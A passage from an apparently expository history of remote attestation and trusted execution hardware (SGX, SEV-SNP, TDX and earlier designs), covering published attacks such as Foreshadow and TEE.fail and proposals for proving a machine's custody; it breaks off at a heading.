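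The design was meant to revive Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. SELinux alone had to authorise more than 150 distinct requests. McCune and colleagues controlled whole virtual machines instead of files and programs, so they needed only 13 authorisation checks. Five of these apply during normal operation, and the other eight apply only when an administrator sets up policy. The prototype added or changed 871 lines of code.

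They tested it on two PCs, one running the server of a volunteer computing project and the other its client. The two exchanged no traffic until their policies matched and each had accepted the other's measurements. When the researchers started an unapproved program next to the client, the server detected it at the next periodic check and cut the connection. The tests checked whether the system behaved correctly, and the report gives no figures for speed. In *Building a MAC-based Security Architecture for the Xen Opensource Hypervisor*, Sailer, Jaeger and colleagues aimed for near-zero overhead in the hypervisor layer.

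The count of 13 checks makes the system look smaller than it is. Six are in the hypervisor, but the other seven are in the trusted virtual machine, which is about as big as a normal Linux distribution. McCune and colleagues acknowledged that this was too large for a reference monitor and proposed replacing it with specialised code. Like the Integrity Measurement Architecture, the prototype also could not detect attacks on running programs. In the hospital example, Shamon could keep the records among approved virtual machines on the hospital's and the company's computers, but it would not count queries or recognise a second study.

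### Why none was widely adopted

Cooper recalls in *Towards a Trusted Grid Architecture* (2009) that Hewlett-Packard began renting out data-centre capacity around 2001, and that animation studios were among its largest customers. The studios feared that rivals using the same machines might steal a frame of an unreleased film. Hewlett-Packard saw such fears as the main barrier to adoption.

But customers had alternatives that needed no new technology. They could keep sensitive work in-house or rely on contracts and insurance, which Cooper expected many cloud customers would have to do. Cloud providers also treated the details of their systems as trade secrets, and a customer cannot judge a measurement without knowing what software it identifies.

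The designs also worked only if both parties had trusted hardware and a modified operating system or hypervisor, and agreed on a policy language. Property certificates also required somebody to examine the software. Griffin and colleagues saw no generally accepted way for two parties to negotiate security properties, or for one to demonstrate them to the other. Six months later, Bussani and colleagues still listed a common policy language as an open problem, along with translating policies for each type of machine and deciding from measurements whether a machine complied. They also warned that attestation reports from every component could overwhelm the controllers. Laboratories that might certify properties and manufacturers whose machines might report them each had little reason to act before the other.

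Some parts did spread, such as the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which Linux adopted in 2009. But even a complete system would have left the hospital exposed to the company that ran the server. In Shamon, the trusted computing base included the virtual machine from which a provider's administrators would normally manage the computer. The hardware of the time also kept the records unencrypted in main memory while a program used them, so an operator with physical access could copy them without causing any of the checks to fail.

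## Enclaves and confidential virtual machines, 2000 to 2023

The Integrity Measurement Architecture and Shamon measured everything a machine ran, and a remote party had to trust all of it. From 2000, other researchers tried to remove the need to trust most of the machine. They put the protection inside the processor chip, treated the operating system and the memory chips as hostile, and measured only the program that handled the secret data.

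### XOM and the AEGIS processor

*Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software* (Lie, Thekkath and colleagues, 2000) describes XOM, for "execute-only memory", a processor designed to stop software piracy. It contains a private key. As in Yee's copy protection, a vendor encrypts a program with a session key and encrypts that key for one customer's processor, but the program runs on the main processor.

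XOM tags each value in its registers and caches with the program that produced it, and raises an error if a different program tries to read it. When a value leaves the chip for main memory, XOM encrypts it and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key. The operating system has to save a program's registers when it switches to another program, so XOM has an instruction that gives the operating system those registers in encrypted form.

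An attacker can tamper with encrypted memory by inserting made-up data, moving a valid block to another address, or restoring an old block. XOM's MAC exposes made-up data and, because it covers the address, moved blocks. But an old block restored to its original address still has a valid MAC, and Lie and colleagues conceded that they had no strong protection against this replay attack. If the hospital's program kept its count of queries in memory, the company could restore the value 1,000 after every answer.

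Suh, Clarke and colleagues, in *The aegis Processor Architecture for Tamper-Evident and Tamper-Resistant Processing*, closed this gap at MIT. (Their AEGIS has no connection with the 1997 boot system.) One of their two methods uses a hash tree. For four blocks of memory a, b, c and d, the top of the tree is

root = H( H(a | b) | H(c | d) ).

The chip stores the root internally and the other hashes in ordinary memory. To check a, it fetches b and H(c | d), recomputes the root and compares it with the stored one. An attacker can restore the old a and every old hash outside the chip, but the recomputed root will not match the stored root, which the chip updated at the last write. A tree over 2ⁿ blocks needs n hashes per check, so 128 megabytes in 64-byte blocks would need 21. Keeping recently used hashes on the chip shortens most checks. The other method checks a whole series of memory accesses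 at once, just before the chip signs a result.

AEGIS also let a remote owner identify a single program and send it secrets. The chip could sign a message together with the program's hash, and it could decrypt a message only for the program whose hash the sender had named. The hospital could therefore encrypt its key so that only a chosen program on a chosen chip could read it. In simulations with nine standard benchmark programs, the faster integrity check slowed most by less than 5% and the worst by 15%. When all code and data were also encrypted, most slowed by less than 25% and the worst by 55%.

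The MIT group considered a version that trusted no part of the operating system and one that trusted a small kernel. Suh, Fletcher and colleagues (2014), in *AEGIS*, recall that they built the second because doing everything in hardware was complex and restrictive. They also thought that putting all the trusted hardware on one chip had proved the better choice, since attackers had tapped the wires between a processor and a separate TPM.

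### Flicker

McCune, Parno and colleagues (2008), in *Flicker*, isolated a small piece of code on computers already on sale. AMD and Intel had added an instruction for starting a trusted hypervisor while a machine was running. Flicker used AMD's version to run a short program instead:

1. A Linux module saves the state of the operating system and gives the processor the address of a block of code, at most 64 kilobytes long.
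2. The processor shuts out interrupts, debuggers and devices that could read the block. The TPM resets register 17 to zero and extends it with the block's hash.
3. The block runs alone on the machine and can unseal secrets that only it may read.
4. The block erases its secrets and extends the register with hashes of its inputs and outputs, followed by a fixed constant. Linux then resumes.

Software has no other way to reset register 17 to zero, and a restart sets it to a different value. A quote of the register therefore shows that this exact block ran under protection. The constant at the end prevents later software from passing off its own results as the block's.

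An application had to trust as few as 250 lines of Flicker's code. The Xen hypervisor would have added almost 50,000 lines, plus the Linux system that manages it. But a program that set up an encrypted channel to a remote party needed most of Flicker's optional modules, which together have about 4,300 lines.

Most of the delay came from the TPM. Starting the block took 14 milliseconds, but unsealing took about 900 and a quote about 970. A TPM from another manufacturer took less than half as long for each. In a project that spread calculations over volunteers' computers, these delays took up 47% of each session if the block did one second of useful work, and 10% if it did eight. The rest of the computer was paused during each session. For the hospital's 1,000 queries, unsealing alone would add 15 minutes.

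Flicker did not protect against an attacker who monitors the connection between processor and memory, where the hospital's records would still be readable while the block ran.

### Building an enclave with Intel SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) combined isolation and memory encryption in an ordinary processor. Intel published the design in 2013 and began selling processors with it in 2015. The processor protects an enclave inside a program, while the rest of the program and the operating system run as usual.

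McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, in *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, describe how the host's own untrusted software builds the enclave:

1. It creates an empty enclave and fixes its range of addresses.
2. It adds code and data in pages of 4 kilobytes. The processor logs each page's address and permissions.
3. It has the processor measure the contents in pieces of 256 bytes, so a full page takes 16 steps.
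4. It asks the processor to finish the enclave. The processor checks a certificate, signed by the developer, that states the expected measurement. If the two agree, the processor accepts no more pages and allows the enclave to run.

The measurement, called MRENCLAVE, is a hash of the whole log. If the operating system alters a page, puts two pages at the same address or skips a measurement, the hash changes. The processor also records MRSIGNER, a hash of the developer's public key, which is the same for every enclave the developer signs.

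Anyone can read the code and data before they enter the enclave, so the hospital's program must contain no secrets when it is loaded and must receive the key to the records after attestation.

### What the processor withholds from the operating system

Enclave pages sit in a reserved part of memory. For each page, the processor records which enclave owns it, at what address that enclave may use it, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. The processor checks each software access to a page against this record. To any program outside the enclave, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS, the page looks like memory that does not exist. The processor also blocks devices from reading these pages directly.

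The operating system still decides which physical page each address maps to. If it swapped two of an enclave's pages to make the program read the wrong data, their addresses would no longer match the recorded ones. The operating system also handles interrupts, but before it takes over, the processor saves the enclave's registers inside the enclave and replaces them with dummy values.

A separate unit in the processor encrypts enclave data on its way to the memory chips and detects changes and replays when the data come back. Intel's first version did this for a region of 128 megabytes, of which enclaves could typically use about 93.5. An enclave that needs more must move pages to ordinary memory. For each page moved out, the processor picks a new version number, encrypts the page, and computes a MAC over the contents, the number and the page's record. It keeps the number in protected memory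 and clears it when the page returns, so the operating system can bring back only the latest copy, and only once.

In 2021 Intel introduced a server version of SGX with up to 512 gigabytes of enclave memory. According to *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022), this version no longer protects against someone who attacks the hardware to change memory or replay its old contents. The larger memory suits the analysis company's server better, but the hospital has to rely more on the company's physical security.

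### From a report to a quote

Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, explain how an enclave identifies itself to another on the same chip and to a party elsewhere. Only the first, local attestation, happens entirely in the processor. The reporting enclave names a target enclave and calls an instruction that produces a report containing the reporting enclave's two measurements, the version of the hardware's trusted parts and 256 bits of the enclave's own data. The instruction adds a MAC using a key that only it and the target enclave on that chip can obtain. If the target can verify the MAC, both enclaves are on the same chip.

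A remote party does not have that key. Intel therefore supplies a quoting enclave, which turns reports into signed evidence. For the hospital, the steps are:

1. The hospital sends a nonce.
2. The study program creates a new key pair inside its enclave. It puts a hash of the public key and its response to the nonce into a report for the quoting enclave.
3. The quoting enclave verifies the report's MAC and replaces it with a signature. The result is a quote.
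4. The hospital checks the signature, the nonce and MRENCLAVE, then encrypts the key to the records with the program's public key.

The company's server carries all these messages, but the private key never leaves the enclave. At first the signature used an extension of Direct Anonymous Attestation, which showed only that the chip belonged to a group of genuine Intel processors, and verifiers could check it through a service that Intel ran. Intel later added a method for data centres that lets verifiers use their own infrastructure. The signing key depends on the version of the processor's firmware, so a verifier can tell an updated chip from one with a known flaw.

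### Haven and VC3

Code in an enclave cannot call the operating system directly, so developers had to divide their programs into a protected part and an unprotected part. Baumann, Peinado and Hunt of Microsoft Research avoided this in *Shielding Applications from an Untrusted Cloud with Haven* (2014) by putting a whole application into the enclave together with a version of Windows rebuilt as a library.

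The application calls this library as if it were normal Windows. The library passes the few requests it cannot handle, such as storing a block of data, to the host through a layer called the shield. The shield encrypts files and checks the host's replies, because a hostile operating system could otherwise attack the program by giving false answers, such as reporting that memory already in use is free.

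Haven ran Microsoft's SQL Server database and the Apache web server without changes. SGX processors were not yet on sale, so the team used an emulator. Haven also exposed gaps in Intel's design. For example, Windows programs request memory and change its permissions as they run, but a finished enclave could not accept new pages. Intel revised the specification partly as a result. Haven's trusted computing base was large, since the hospital would have to trust the Windows library as well as the application.

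*VC3* (Schuster, Costa and colleagues, 2015) instead kept the enclave small. It protects MapReduce jobs, in which many computers each process part of a large data set (the "map" step) and others combine the partial results (the "reduce" step). Hadoop, the software that distributes these jobs, runs entirely outside the enclaves and moves encrypted data between machines without being able to read it.

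Each enclave starts with a small public loader. After attestation, it receives keys and decrypts the customer's map and reduce code, so the cloud company sees neither the data nor the program. Hadoop could still drop some of the data or process it twice. The enclaves therefore keep encrypted records of what they have processed, which let the customer confirm that the result is complete.

On common benchmarks, VC3's average overhead compared with unprotected Hadoop was negligible. It rose to 4.5% with an optional safeguard against programming errors that write to the wrong part of memory, and to 8% with one that also covered reads. SGX hardware was not yet available, so the researchers simulated its effect on speed. VC3 required jobs written for it, whereas Haven ran existing programs.

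### Protecting whole virtual machines

Cloud customers already rented virtual machines and did not want to rewrite the operating systems and programs that ran on them. A confidential virtual machine lets them run all of this software under the hardware's protection.

AMD's first version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a different key, and a separate security processor on the chip manages the keys. A second version, SEV-ES, also encrypts the virtual machine's registers when the hypervisor takes over. Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, say this fixed an error in SEV that could leak sensitive information to the hypervisor through the registers.

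The first two versions hid memory from the hypervisor but did not stop it from overwriting an encrypted page with an older copy or putting a different physical page behind an address. SEV-SNP, which reached the market in 2021, adds a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and the page's address in that machine. The processor lets only a page's owner write to it. The virtual machine must also accept each page before using it, and if the hypervisor later changes the assignment, the next access causes an error.

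For attestation, AMD's security processor hashes the virtual machine's starting memory and its layout into a launch digest. SEV and SEV-ES could attest only at launch. With SEV-SNP, the virtual machine can request a signed report at any time and include data such as a public key in it, but the digest still describes the virtual machine's state at launch.

Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which arrived in its server processors in 2023. The TDX module, software signed by Intel, runs in a special processor mode between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The hypervisor has to go through the module to add or remove a protected page. The module measures the virtual machine's starting contents and provides four registers that work like those of a TPM. The guest system can extend these registers with measurements of the kernel and programs it loads later. An SGX quoting enclave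 then signs the evidence.

| | SGX | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hardware measures | The enclave's pages, their addresses and permissions | The virtual machine's starting memory and layout | The starting memory and layout, plus whatever the guest adds to four registers |
| Trusted computing base | Processor and firmware, Intel's quoting enclave, and the code in the enclave | Processor, AMD's security firmware, and the guest's operating system and programs | Processor and firmware, the TDX module, Intel's quoting enclave, and the guest's operating system and programs |
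| Can a hypervisor change or replay memory? | No | No | No |
| Can someone with access to the memory chips do so? | Not on the 2015 design, but yes on the 2021 server version | Yes, though the data are encrypted | Optional checksums detect changes but not replays |
| Who signs the evidence | The quoting enclave, with a key that Intel's certificates support | The security processor, with a key that AMD certifies | The quoting enclave, with a key that Intel's certificates support |

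The answers on hypervisors describe the designs, and researchers have since broken several of their implementations. The choice affects how much software the hospital has to review. An SGX measurement can identify the study program alone. With a confidential virtual machine, the hospital also has to assess an operating system, and a bug anywhere in that system could expose the records.

### Rollback and monotonic counters

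All the replay protection in the table ends when the enclave or virtual machine shuts down. To keep data after that, an enclave has to seal them in a file on the operator's disk. As with the TPM, the operator can replace the file with an older copy, which is called a rollback attack. McCune and colleagues give the example of a user who changes a password after it has become public. An attacker who restores the old password file can log in with the old password.

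The defence is again a hardware counter that only goes up, known as a monotonic counter. In the scheme that McCune and colleagues outline, the program works as follows:

- **To seal data d**, it raises the counter, reads the new value j, and seals d and j together.
- **To unseal**, it decrypts the file to get d and a value j′, reads the counter, and accepts d only if j′ equals the counter.

Suppose the hospital's file records 1,000 queries left and a counter value of 7. After a query, the counter stands at 8, and the new file records 999 queries left and a counter value of 8. If the company restores the old file, the program stops because the file's 7 does not match the counter's 8.

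If the power fails after the counter reaches 8 but before the new file is on the disk, only the old file exists, and an honest company is locked out. McCune and colleagues left this problem open. For a query limit, the program can save the new file first, then raise the counter, and only then give the answer. If a crash leaves the file one step ahead of the counter, the program can safely accept it because the company has not yet received the answer.

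Counters also have to be fast and durable. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) found that incrementing the counter Intel offered with SGX took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and that the counter's memory wore out after about a million writes. In its design, the enclaves in a group, each on a separate machine, keep each other's counts, so an attacker has to reset all the machines to roll one back. This protects the hospital less if the company runs every machine in the group, so the hospital might prefer to keep the count on its own server.

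Confidential virtual machines have the same weakness, since an operator can restore an old copy of an encrypted disk. SGX's sealing keys belong to one processor, so a program that the cloud moves to another server cannot open its own files. If an enclave seals data to MRENCLAVE, only identical code can open it, so every update loses access. If it seals to MRSIGNER, the developer's later versions can read the data too. The hospital should not allow sealing to MRSIGNER if the company signs the enclaves, because the company could then sign a new version that prints the records.

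### What a trusted execution environment does not promise

None of these systems guarantees that a program will run. The operating system on an AEGIS machine can still kill a protected process, and McCune and colleagues left such attacks out of their threat model because a malicious operating system can always switch off the computer. The hospital's data stay secret in that case, but the hospital may never get its results.

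Isolation does not make a program correct either. Suh and colleagues wrote that AEGIS would process data correctly, by which they meant that nobody had tampered with the processing, and they added in a footnote that the code could still have bugs. In their 2014 review they called this a serious limit for cloud services, whose users often cannot see the program and could not keep up with its updates if they could. An enclave also has to handle input from a hostile host, so an error in how it reads a message can give the host access to the enclave.

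A program's behaviour can also reveal secrets. Even when memory is encrypted, an operator may be able to see which addresses a program uses and how long it takes. If the hospital's program looks up one patient's record, the record's position in memory may identify the patient. Suh and colleagues knew of only one complete remedy, fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them. In 2014 it was still more than a billion times slower than ordinary computation, even for simple programs.

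Finally, the hardware does not control what the program outputs. An enclave would return both HIV counts from the earlier example, which together reveal one man's diagnosis, and a quote would show that the approved program had produced them.

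## Attacks on protected hardware, 2015 to 2026

Intel and AMD designed enclaves and confidential virtual machines to withstand an operator who controls all the software on the machine. Since 2015 researchers have broken these designs repeatedly. The vendors have responded to most software attacks with updates, and attestation lets a remote owner require the updated version. Intel and AMD mostly rely on the data centre's physical security to stop attackers from opening the server, although the equipment for attacking an opened server now costs less than $1,000.

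### What the operating system can still see

The operating system still manages an enclave's memory pages. If it withdraws access to a page, the program stops when it next needs that page, and the operating system can identify the page. The order in which a program uses its pages can reveal decisions it based on secret data.

Xu, Cui and Peinado described this weakness in *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015). One of their targets was Haven, a system Peinado had helped design that put whole Windows applications into an enclave. They recovered complete text documents and the outlines of JPEG images from it. The attack needed only control of the operating system, not special equipment or a fault in the processor. Later tools let a hostile host interrupt a protected program after almost every instruction, which makes such measurements much finer.

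*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that Intel and AMD exclude these side channels from their threat models, and that developers can deal with most side channels in the application. For instance, the hospital's program could read every record for every query. Its page use would then reveal nothing, but the program would run more slowly.

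### Foreshadow and the attestation key

Foreshadow, which Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published in August 2018, exploited a fault in Intel's processors. To save time, a processor works ahead on instructions before it finishes checking whether the program may execute them. If the check fails, it discards the results, but they leave traces in its cache that other software can detect by timing memory accesses. Intel's processors could work ahead on enclave data, which are unencrypted inside the chip.

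An attacker who could run software on the machine could read an enclave's secrets without relying on the program inside it. Researchers also read the secrets of Intel's quoting enclave, including the key that signs attestation evidence. With this key, they could forge evidence for any program, whether or not it ran in an enclave.

SGX's anonymous group signatures made the leak worse, because a verifier could not tell which machine's key had leaked. One compromised machine could cast doubt on the evidence from its whole group.

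Intel released new microcode, the updatable low-level code in a processor, that clears the affected cache when an enclave stops running. It also had to replace the attestation keys, because an attestation signed with a patched machine's old key would have been no more trustworthy than one from an attacker.

### Recovery by patch and renewed attestation

After a leak of this kind, recovery takes four steps:

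1. The vendor fixes the fault and raises the firmware's security version number.
2. Each updated processor derives a new signing key, which the vendor certifies.
3. The verifier stops accepting evidence from older versions.
4. The owner attests the machine again, replaces any secrets that the vulnerable machine held and releases the new ones.

The hospital can replace a leaked decryption key in this way, but it cannot take back records that somebody has already copied.

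The third step works only if old firmware cannot pass for new. In AMD's first version of SEV, each chip had one permanent signing key, and the firmware's version was just a field in the signed report. An operator could install old, vulnerable firmware, extract the key and sign reports that claimed the latest version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD changed this for SEV-SNP by deriving the key from the version. Let S be a secret in the chip and H a one-way hash function. In simplified form, firmware with version number v, from 0 to 255, receives the value

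K_v = H applied 255 − v times to S.

Version 10 receives S hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives S hashed 244 times. Version 11 can compute version 10's value by hashing its own once more, but version 10 cannot reverse the hash to get version 11's. If an attacker breaks version 10, the hospital can demand version 11, and the attacker cannot produce the right signature as long as S stays secret.

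### Software attacks on confidential virtual machines

A hypervisor can no longer write directly to the memory of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, but the two still share a processor. CacheWarp (2023) used a faulty cache instruction to return parts of a virtual machine's memory to an earlier state. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists it as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. Google researchers then found that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check microcode signatures, so an administrator of the host could load malicious microcode and read or alter protected virtual machines. AMD rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and supplied corrected firmware to computer makers.

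In October 2025 AMD disclosed another flaw. While SEV-SNP was setting up the table that records who owns each page, an administrator could write to it. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists three affected generations of server processors. Two more attacks followed in 2026, Fabricked, which misroutes data inside the processor during start-up, and StackWarp, which corrupts the protected machine's program flow. AMD has generally answered such attacks with updates that raise the version number, so the four steps apply.

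The attack Shen and Qin published in May 2026 has no such remedy on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, sold as EPYC Milan. They obtained S itself, and whoever knows S can compute the signing key for every version, including future ones. To carry out the attack, the operator needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the motherboard's firmware, which server management tools allow without opening the case. Shen and Qin used an old flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor. The chip protected S against reading but not properly against changes, which allowed them to work out its value.

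AMD responded in its notice *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* that the first part was a "legacy attack" it had mitigated in 2021. It told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the extraction of S, because that attack depended on the older flaw. This reply is adequate for a customer who worries about intruders on an honest operator's updated server, but a dishonest operator can reinstall the vulnerable firmware, extract S and then sign evidence that the server is fully updated. A verifier cannot detect this from the version number, so a hospital that distrusts the operator would have to refuse that generation of chips.

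### Why encrypted memory repeats itself

The physical attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Intel and AMD encrypt blocks of 16 bytes with a key K and a value T that the processor computes from the block's address. For data P, the memory holds

C = E(K, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T,

where E is the encryption function and ⊕ means exclusive or. The same data look different at two addresses because T differs. But if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, C is the same both times. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

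Suppose the hospital's program copies each patient's HIV result, padded with zeros, into the same block of memory before processing it. The block takes only two values, so only two ciphertexts reach the memory chips. An operator who knows one patient's result can match it to its ciphertext and learn every other patient's result. Cryptographic programs are vulnerable too, because many reuse a small set of values as they work through a secret key.

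The SGX design of 2015 included a counter that changed on every write, which made each ciphertext different and exposed an attacker who put back an old one. Storing and checking counters takes more space and time as memory grows. The AEGIS processor's hash tree would need 34 hashes per check for a terabyte of memory, up from 21 for 128 megabytes. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on defences against side channels, explains that values changing on every write do not scale to the gigabytes of memory that virtual machines use.

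Without counters, an attacker who can reach the memory can recognise repeated data and restore old data that the processor will decrypt as if they were current. Intel (2026) states that its encryption protects confidentiality only against a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext once, for example by removing the memory chips from a machine. Programs can make repeated data harder to recognise by mixing new random data into each write, but this takes extra memory.

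On earlier SEV-SNP processors, the hypervisor could also read the ciphertext, so an operator could look for repeats in it with software alone. AMD's newest processors block this with Ciphertext Hiding. Someone connected to the memory bus can still see all its traffic.

### Four attacks on memory modules

BadRAM (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2024) gave the processor a false memory size. Each memory module stores a description of itself, which the researchers changed so that the module reported twice its real capacity. Two addresses then led to the same memory cell, and the processor's ownership check on one address did not cover the other. An attacker could save encrypted data and restore it later, which was enough to fake the launch measurement of an SEV-SNP machine and hide a backdoor in it. On some modules that lack write protection, software can make the change without physical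 access. AMD released firmware that checks for such duplicate addresses at start-up.

In autumn 2025 some of the same researchers defeated the start-up check with Battering RAM. They put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a DDR4 memory module and its slot. The board behaves normally while the computer starts, then creates the duplicate addresses.

WireTap and TEE.fail record memory traffic without altering it. WireTap (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) recorded ciphertext from DDR4 servers and recovered an SGX attestation key from the repetitions. Less than a month later, a largely overlapping team published *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), which extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The name refers to the trusted execution environment (TEE), the general term for enclaves and confidential virtual machines. *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work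 had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The team built its own with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand measuring instruments.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the attacker obtained | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | About $10 | False launch measurements for SEV-SNP machines | AMD added a check at start-up |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Data in SGX enclaves, and false launch measurements on SEV-SNP | Outside the threat model |
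| WireTap | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key, in under 45 minutes | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and a program's signing key from an SEV-SNP machine | Outside the threat model, with no fix planned |

The Intel machines in the TEE.fail experiments were fully updated, and Intel's verification software gave them its best rating, "UpToDate". With a key from such a machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign evidence for software that ran with no protection. They also presented Nvidia's attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. A programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model then passed Nvidia's checks while their work ran entirely unprotected.

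Researchers recovered a signing key from the widely used OpenSSL library on AMD's newest processors with Ciphertext Hiding switched on. The code was "constant-time", meaning that neither its speed nor the memory addresses it uses depend on the secret. This is the standard defence against side channels, but it does not help when the stored values themselves repeat.

### One machine's secrets or everyone's

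The extent of the damage depends on which secret leaks. An attacker who obtains a program's secrets can read or alter that program's data. If the hospital's records leak from one enclave, other customers of the same company are unaffected.

An attestation key has a wider reach, because its holder can claim that any software is running under protection. The keys from TEE.fail and from Shen and Qin's attack each belong to one chip, but a hospital that accepts evidence from any genuine processor will accept evidence signed with either key, wherever the chip is. An attacker can therefore break a single machine, even their own, and impersonate the protected server that the hospital expects. If the hospital accepts only listed chips, the key works only if it came from one of them. A list would not have helped against Foreshadow, because the anonymous signature hid the chip's identity.

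Some systems also share one secret among all their machines. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs confidential programs in SGX enclaves, gave every participating machine the same master key. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to forge attestation. This exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

The vendors' own signing keys are at the top of the chain of trust. Someone who held Intel's or AMD's could certify chips that do not exist. None of the attacks described here obtained these keys. In August 2024 a researcher announced that he had extracted what he called the root of trust for SGX, but the keys he extracted were stored inside a processor and were not Intel's signing keys. Intel (2024) replied that the machines lacked current mitigations and that their makers had not configured them as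 Intel recommends.

### The vendors' threat model and the customers'

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement said that the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. Both companies had published these limits before the attacks. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update could change how existing processors encrypt memory.

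In a large cloud data centre, guards and access controls make it hard to install an interposer in a running server, and an attacker would need inside help, so the vendors' position is reasonable there. Many customers, however, bought protected hardware so that they would not have to trust the operator. In open blockchain networks, anyone could add a machine by presenting valid attestation evidence, so an attacker could take part with a server at home. Some of these networks had told their users that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. Dan Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) blames exaggerated promises and misconceptions among large and small companies.

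The vendors' documents are accurate, but the protections they describe depend on the server being physically secure, which attestation does not show. An "UpToDate" result means that the processor is genuine and has its updates, and it looks the same whether the server is in a guarded building or a garage. Customers had some reason to read it as a general assurance of safety.

The WireTap researchers advised open networks not to let arbitrary machines join as trusted nodes, and the networks largely changed their rules. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which is building such a network, reports that every network that published a response either already had other admission controls or added them afterwards.

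### Proving who holds the machine

New hardware could fix the underlying problem, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for it unrealistic. The desktop version of SGX, whose encryption varied with every write, has been discontinued, partly for performance reasons. Several groups have instead proposed adding evidence of who has custody of a machine.

The simplest method is a list of chips that somebody has checked. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement in which a server's owner links the platform's identifier to the owner's name. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft, sets out the format. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid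 for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods.

In a related option, AMD issues each cloud provider its own signing key, so that a report identifies the provider. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation issue and revoke certificates for its chips and covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It added about 5 milliseconds to verifying an Intel quote. Its Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

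Two other proposals rely less on the owner's claims. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) links the protected machine to a TPM that the data centre has certified. A quote from a hardware TPM takes about 550 milliseconds, and any weakness in the TPM also weakens the scheme. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, sends witnesses to confirm where a chip is and records it in a shared register after a majority vote. These visits are costly, and the Ritual engineer doubts that the method can scale.

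A processor's past custody also matters. An attacker could extract its key, sell it to a reputable data centre and use the key months later, once the chip's identifier is on lists of trusted machines. Elod raised this risk for second-hand processors in a question on Intel's support forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a server changes owners, which gives the platform a new identifier that endorsements of the old one don't match. The new owner has to reset the machine before endorsing it and guard it from then on.

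One reader of the Ritual engineer's essay asked whether its advice came down to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. To a large extent it does, though customers have to trust them with less than they would without protected hardware. The provider has to keep people away from the memory modules, but a remote intruder or an administrator without access to the building still has to get past the enclave's protections.

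An endorsement that the analysis company signs for its own server gives the hospital little assurance, because the company itself might attach the interposer. The hospital could require a server in an independent data centre whose operator signs the chip's identity. The hospital would then depend on the operator's guards and staff, and on the operator refusing if the company asked to open the machine.

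## Connecting attestation evidence to the right machine, 2006 to 2026

Genuine evidence can mislead a remote party if it comes from the wrong machine, an earlier time or the far end of a different connection. The certificates show that a genuine chip signed the evidence, and a nonce shows that it did so recently, but neither shows that the chip is in the machine about to receive the hospital's key.

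*Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (Goldman, Perez and Sailer, 2006) described the problem for web servers with a TPM. A client connects to a server over SSL, checks the server's certificate and asks for a quote through the encrypted connection. An attacker who has taken over the server can pass the request to another server that runs approved software, and return that server's quote. The client then has a valid certificate and a valid quote from different computers. The analysis company could do this with one clean server and one that copies the records.

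Their remedy was for each server to record its own SSL certificate in a TPM register. A relayed quote then lists the other server's certificate, so the client notices the mismatch. They also considered an attacker who steals a server's private SSL key, and proposed an extra certificate linking the server's domain name to its TPM's signing key. They concluded that this would make a stolen SSL key useless, because the attacker's TPM would not match. But the attacker could forward the nonce to the server the key came from, and that server's quote would match every certificate. Researchers returned to this combination of a stolen key and a relay twenty years later.

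Stumpf, Tafreschi and colleagues (2006) explained in *A Robust Integrity Reporting Protocol for Remote Attestation* that such masquerading is possible because attestation does not set up a secure channel by itself.

### The cuckoo attack

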